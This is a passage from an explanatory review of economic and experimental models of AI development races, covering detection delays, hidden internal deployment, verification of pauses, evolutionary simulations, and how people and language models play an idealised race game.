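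Two firms with equally advanced technology progress at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. In an August revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh justify the permanence by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but its profits fall as its rival advances further. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends once both have stopped.

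### A ceiling on the race

Each step forward raises a firm's profits but risks losing them all in a disaster. If its rival stood still, a firm would stop once the hazard reached the rate at which further progress raised its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, no equilibrium goes past the point where two level firms would each stop if the other stood still.

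In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology. When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit, and 0.5 of that comes from taking share from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 at the ceiling of about 3.5 units.

The proof works backwards. If one firm stops at the ceiling, the other sees this, has nothing to gain from going on alone, and stops too. Each firm therefore knows that its own stop would end the race, with the two still level and no danger left. Continuing would be worth less than that even if the rival were certain to stand still.

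The race is still unsafe when each firm sees all of its rival's choices. In the example, a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop after about 1.9 units, when the probability of a disaster is 44 percent. If the race continues to the ceiling, the probability rises to 78 percent. Every equilibrium ends between 1.9 units and the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the hazard ending when development stops. If the hazard instead persisted at the level the firms had reached, they would have a reason to stop only if further development increased it. A severe but constant hazard would then not end the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage of development would prolong the race, because firms already facing a high hazard have less future profit to protect.

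### Late news

If a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, then a firm that has heard nothing can't know whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

Another example in the paper isolates the effect of the delay. A firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate α of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 0.25. The discount rate r is 0.1 and the hazard λ is a constant 1, so a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. From the beginning, the hazard exceeds the gain, so both firms would stop at once if news were immediate. The table shows what different courses of action are worth to a firm, per unit of its current profit.

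| Course of play | Average delay of 2 | Average delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now, the firm stops when it hears | 5.45 | 6.88 |
| The firm stops now, the rival stops when it hears | 3.24 | 4.68 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, the rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first falls behind and stays exposed to disaster until its rival hears. If the wait is long enough, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. With the paper's formula, this happens when the average delay exceeds

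(λ − α + β)/(rα).

If the delay is longer than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes a disaster certain. Both firms stopping at the start is also an equilibrium, but neither firm can bring it about by stopping alone.

In the example, the limit is 15 units of time. At that delay, the news has only a 6 percent chance of arriving before a disaster, but a firm would still gamble on it because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Less patient firms need much faster news. At a discount rate of 1, the limit falls to 1.5 units, and the news must have at least a 40 percent chance of arriving first.

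With a shorter delay, the race in the example ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but the firms may still go past the ceiling. Each would rather stop second, as the table shows, so each waits for the other to stop. Economists call this a war of attrition. Quick detection limits the waiting because a firm that holds out gains an advantage only until it learns that its rival has stopped, while racing together harms both firms the whole time.

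Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay. Their bound is loose, and in the example it applies only to average delays below about 0.05. At a delay of 0.01, it allows an expected overshoot of up to 0.18, which corresponds to a disaster risk of up to 16 percent. Halving the delay roughly halves both limits.

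### Doubts about whether the rival would stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival weighs profit against danger the same way it does. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival is rational in this sense only with some probability, and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees. They call a rival that never stops "crazy", but one that thought the danger negligible would behave the same way.

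The outcome depends on the level of trust. When trust is low, in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, rational firms may stop together at the start, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rival to race until the rival hears that it has stopped, so racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium.

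The boundaries depend on the delay. These are the boundaries in the same example, expressed as the probability that the rival is rational:

| Average delay | Every equilibrium races forever below | Endless racing is no longer certain in any equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose two firms each give the other an 8.3 percent chance of being rational. If news of a rival's choice takes 4 units of time on average to arrive, the firms can stop together at once. If it takes 2 units or 1, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes half a unit, stopping is possible again. As detection improves, cooperation therefore becomes impossible at an average delay of 2.3 units and possible again at 0.56.

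The harm comes from the temptation to check that a rival has stopped before stopping. A firm that is supposed to stop at the same time as its rival could instead keep racing until it learns that the rival has stopped. This protects it from being left behind by a rival that never stops, but creates extra danger if the rival has stopped. At an average delay of 2, checking reduces the firm's payoff against a rational rival from 10 to 5.45. At a delay of 1, the payoff falls only to 6.88. The firm therefore loses less by checking when the delay is shorter, and if both firms prefer to check, neither stops.

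When firms learn of each other's choices sooner, a firm that stops first also spends less time as the only one stopped. Cutting the delay from 2 to 1 raises the value of stopping first from 3.24 to 4.68. Once this value is high enough, a firm will stop without waiting for its rival, and cooperation no longer depends on both firms stopping at the same time.

The recovery is weak at first. The proven upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational. For the firms with a delay of half a unit and 8.3 percent trust, meaning an 8.3 percent probability that a rival is rational, the limit is 90 percent. At 50 percent trust, it is under 1 percent. Even then, in three quarters of cases at least one of the two firms is of the type that never stops, and monitoring does not change that.

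The low levels of trust in the table also reflect how much the firms in the example value the distant future. With a discount rate of 1 and a delay of half a unit of time, the firms race forever in every equilibrium if trust is below 47 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh warn that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume after stopping. A threat to resume could keep both firms racing past the ceiling, but it could also support an agreement to stop earlier.

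### Progress that stays inside the company

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume after stopping, and the main results assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. The capability earns profits, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is released.

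Suppose both firms have agreed to advance at the speed of safety, g, but one secretly races at speed 1. It gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time, and the rival notices only after a delay of L, when the lead has reached L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but since both firms now advance at the same speed, the lead is permanent.

To find the longest lag at which pacing survives, compare the value of cheating with the value of pacing. Assume a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold, and start counting when the cheat's first hidden progress reaches the market. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's future profits lose value at the rate

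c = r + λ − α + βg.

Once the rival races too, the rate rises to d = r + λ − α + β. Cheating is therefore worth

1/c − (1/c − 1/d) × exp(−cL)

per unit of current profit. With no lag this is 1/d, the value of an open race. It rises towards 1/c as the lag grows.

In the example from the pacing model, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and the hazard is 0.9, so c = 2.4 and d = 2.9. Pacing is worth 0.4, and cheating is worth between 0.345 and 0.417, depending on the lag L. The two are equal when exp(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives a lag of 0.61 and a hidden lead of 0.30. At longer lags, each firm would do better by cheating, so joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

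| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Lead a cheat has built by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

At a hazard of 1, the value of cheating never exceeds 0.4, even if the rival never finds out, so the danger alone is enough to keep the firms to the agreed pace. At hazards below 0.5, the lower cutoff, no lag in detecting cheating is short enough to keep them to it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

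If firms discount at 10 percent a year, a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years, far longer than any company keeps an AI system to itself. Lags of a few months matter only when the hazard barely justifies pacing. At a hazard of 0.51, for example, the limit on the lag is about three months. The model also assumes that systems do no harm before release, although using them internally also raises concerns.

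Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. For example, a firm could let an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, work inside the company and track what it has built. This would shorten or remove the delay before rivals see a firm's progress, so a firm that secretly started racing would soon face a rival that was racing too.

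Outsiders currently see little of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and officials know especially little about systems that companies use only internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such systems as harder to monitor than released ones. It considers whistleblowers, interviews by international authorities, spies and cyber espionage as ways to learn about secret projects. An embedded evaluator needs the company's consent, but a company has a reason to consent if it wants its rival to believe its claims.

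### Why a long pause is harder to police

The deployment lag is fixed, but the time available to react to cheating can shrink during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that have both halted capability research. A follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing, it would need only 8.6 months if it restarted after 12 months of compliance, and 5.7 months after 24, even though the visible gap would be unchanged.

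Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race, which follows if the other country detects the advance in time. Cheating is no better than cooperating once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation within 12 months requires inspectors who would uncover an ongoing violation after 31 months on average. Two years into the pause, they need to be able to do so in 15 months. The cost of monitoring to each country rises from 0.86 to 1.80 over that period, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so the countries stop being willing to pay after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay until month 31.8, and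 if it cost twice as much, they would never start. A commitment to equal safety research, verified along with the pause, makes cooperation safer and keeps them willing to pay until month 25.5.

Closer rivals have less time. At the start, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the baseline cost.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and they treat being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss in itself. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, this kind of cheating would not be decisive.

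The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan uses the simulation's 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so detection deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can last only from then until month 10.4.

### Knowing a rival's position and watching its conduct

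In these results, seeing more of what rivals do lowers the risk, apart from the temptation to check, whereas in the 2013 model knowing everyone's capabilities often raises it. Developers in the 2013 model learn each other's fixed capabilities and then choose their precautions once. A developer who discovers that a rival is close can respond only by cutting precautions, and nobody can react to the cut. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms observe their rivals' actions and can respond to them.

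In the first example, developers A and B were evenly matched. When A cut its safety level from 1 to 0.75, its payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.56, then fell to 0.28 once B replied. Suppose now that each developer keeps every precaution until it sees the other cut. A then loses by cutting if the chance that B replies in time is above 22 percent, and no larger or smaller cut would do better. The same is true for B. Only the visibility of their actions has changed from the first example, since their knowledge of capabilities is the same.

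This restraint fails close to the finish, when too little time is left to respond. It also requires news about a competitor's conduct. From a safety warning of the kind Ding models, a competitor can infer that a lab has probably advanced, but not that the lab will hold back. As an example of how competitors respond to news of progress, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

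Repeated measurements of a lab's capability reveal both its position and its speed, so in practice the two kinds of knowledge overlap. An evaluator inside the lab would have both. If the rivals were close and had no agreement, publishing the measurements could intensify the race, as the 2013 model predicts. If they had agreed on a pace, the evaluator could report only whether the lab was keeping to it, which its rivals need to know for their threat to resume racing to work.

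## How simulated populations, people and language models play race games

The models described so far assume that developers work out their best reply to each other. Evolutionary models instead simulate a population of developers that follow simple rules and copy whoever earns more. Researchers have since turned one of these models into an experiment, first with people playing the developers and then with language models.

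### Short races in a simulated population

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race between two developers over W steps. In each round, a developer takes precautions or skips them, and skipping them makes it v times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its own earnings but not its rival's. One that skips them half the time faces half the risk.

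Some developers in the population are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditional. Conditional developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. After racing in pairs, developers compare their average earnings per round and tend to adopt the rule that earned more.

In a short race, the prize outweighs any income earned during it. The table shows a developer's expected prize per round, as a multiple of B/W. An unsafe developer finishes in W/v rounds, so its prize per round is v times as large as a safe developer's.

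| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

Each developer gets 1/2 if both are safe and (1 − p)v/2 if both are unsafe. As a group, they therefore earn more by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/v.

Imitation favours safety only under a stricter condition. Safe developers are more likely to take over an unsafe population than the reverse if they earn more when the population is half safe and half unsafe. This requires the first row of the table to add up to more than the second:

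p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though all the developers would earn more if they were all safe. Han and colleagues would require precautions only in this range, because safety spreads without a requirement when the risk is higher, and developers earn more by taking the risk when it is lower.

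The speed advantage can be small. As v approaches 1, the thresholds approach 0 and 67 percent, because finishing even slightly earlier wins the whole prize. Conditional developers do no better than those that are always safe, because they fall behind in the first round and never catch up.

With N developers, the 3 in the formula becomes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). At v = 1.5, the risk above which safety spreads rises from 78 percent with two developers to 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five. The threshold for the group's earnings stays at 33 percent. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

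### Long races and shared disasters

When the prize is distant, income earned during the race matters more. In the main example, two developers divide a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost 1 per round. Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.

If nobody detects unsafe development, the group earns more by being safe only when the risk p is above 50 percent. But conditional developers prevail over unsafe ones whenever p is above 25 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when p is between these two values.

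This advice rests on two questionable features of the model. It measures social welfare by the developers' average earnings, so harm to anyone else doesn't count. Its payoff formula also gives conditional developers no risk of disaster, even when they copy an unsafe rival in nearly every round. If they faced the same risk as that rival, they would prevail only if the risk exceeded 50 percent, and there would be no range in which safety spreads against the group's interest.

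Han and colleagues also consider disasters that destroy a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, these disasters change neither threshold, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has almost no earnings to lose. In a long race, they make unsafe development more common, because developing safely no longer protects a developer from its rival's disaster. If the safe rival loses everything, conditional developers prevail only above 50 percent.

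No developer in this model considers who is ahead, and conditional developers respond only to their rival's last move. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the rule that a larger lead means more safety.

### When some developers have more rivals than others

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* models this race on a network of up to about a thousand developers. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and it races against and copies only its neighbours.

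On a grid where each developer has four neighbours, unsafe development is about as common as when everyone races everyone else. It is much less common in short races when a few developers, called hubs, have many connections and most have few. This is probably because a hub adds up its earnings from many races, so its neighbours are likely to copy it. Being copied hurts an unsafe hub, which soon has to share the prize with unsafe neighbours, but helps a safe hub, which wins half the prize against safe neighbours and nothing against unsafe ones.

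The improvement almost disappears if the simulation divides each developer's earnings by its number of rivals. The improvement therefore depends on well-connected developers earning more in total, not just on the shape of the network.

In long races, hubs (developers with more rivals than others) favoured unsafe development, sometimes even when the group would have earned more by being safe. But making the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, so the paper suggests regulating a few influential developers first. It did not examine whether developers behave differently when they are ahead or behind, and being a hub does not mean having a lead.

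### People in the race

Domingos and Han used the same payoffs per round in an online experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, 340 of whom completed it. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

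Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which erased everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

A tiny lead greatly raised a player's expected earnings in this game. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. A player who made one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival would win by half a step and earn an expected 103 units. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player would earn an expected 99 units.

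After the first round, people made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, which didn't differ significantly, and added the 10 percent group later. They also measured each person's willingness to gamble before the race, but it didn't predict unsafe choices.

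The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Position had a smaller effect, which depended on the previous moves. This table shows the estimated effect of being one full step further behind, calculated from the most detailed regression.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice |
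|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

A player who would choose unsafe development half the time when level would choose it 57 percent of the time when a step behind, a 34 percent increase in the odds. A player falls a step behind by choosing safe development for two rounds while the rival chooses unsafe development. The effect of being behind is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices.

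Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to make another. A simpler regression that doesn't separate players by their previous choice shows no clear effect of position. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The results give some support to the prediction that players who are behind gamble, but only for players who have just made a safe choice.

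### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played this game at the same three risk levels. Each model played 30 two-player races against itself. The table shows how often people and five of the models made unsafe choices. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% | Weight of the progress gap |
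|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% | 27% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22 and 33 percent of the time, respectively, in the first five rounds. Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The Gemini models also became safer as the risk rose, and by more than people did.

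The last column comes from statistical models that predict a player's next choice from five facts about the race. It shows how much weight the gap in progress had in the prediction, but not whether being behind made a player more or less safe. The weight was 4 percent for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. The 44 percent for GPT-5-nano means little, because its unsafe choices were rare and the statistical model hardly ever identified them. For people, the rival's previous move had a weight of 48 percent, more than three times that of the gap.

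Play also varied far more between people than between runs of any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every run of Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people on average, but its sequences of moves differed from theirs, and half fitted none of the patterns.

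Pham and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano in races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent when it was in the middle and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position. The number of companies had no consistent effect on either model, but changing that number also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

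The pattern in GPT-5-nano reversed when the instructions described its company's executive as willing to take risks. It then made unsafe choices 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices move a company further, so companies that make them are more likely to take the lead. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking executive raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, which is much more than any difference between positions.

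A correctly formatted move doesn't prove that a model understands the race. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven models may understand the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

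### From the game to real developers

These experiments show that rivals can push each other towards unsafe choices even when the danger is private. They are much weaker evidence of how often a real company would cut precautions. A company's decisions involve many people, last for years and face scrutiny from regulators and customers, whereas participants spent about 20 minutes on the experiment for a prize of £2. The language model results are also poor evidence of how executives would behave, because a sentence describing the executive can greatly change the models' behavior.

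*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and AI companies. The companies usually ended up racing, and often emphasised safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. A side that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI, an option that players in the simpler experiments don't have.

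These observations come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The observations make it plausible that public commitments to safety can differ from internal decisions. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't measure how the size of a lead affected precautions, so we can't tell from the sessions whether leaders or laggards were more careful.

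The experiments with people and language models recorded leads, but players created those leads through their own choices. A player inclined to take risks will tend to get ahead and to keep making unsafe choices, which can hide any caution that a lead produces. Experimenters could separate the effect of a lead from the player's inclination to take risks by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start and varying its size. In this game, a leader with a head start of one step could choose safely for one round against an unsafe rival and still be half a step ahead. After a second such round, the players would be level.

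A second change would be to let one player's disaster wipe out both players' earnings, which would give a leader the same reason to win early as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the existing experiments, a laggard also risks nothing by making unsafe choices unless it catches up, so it has less to lose by gambling than a company whose failed attempt could harm itself and everyone else.
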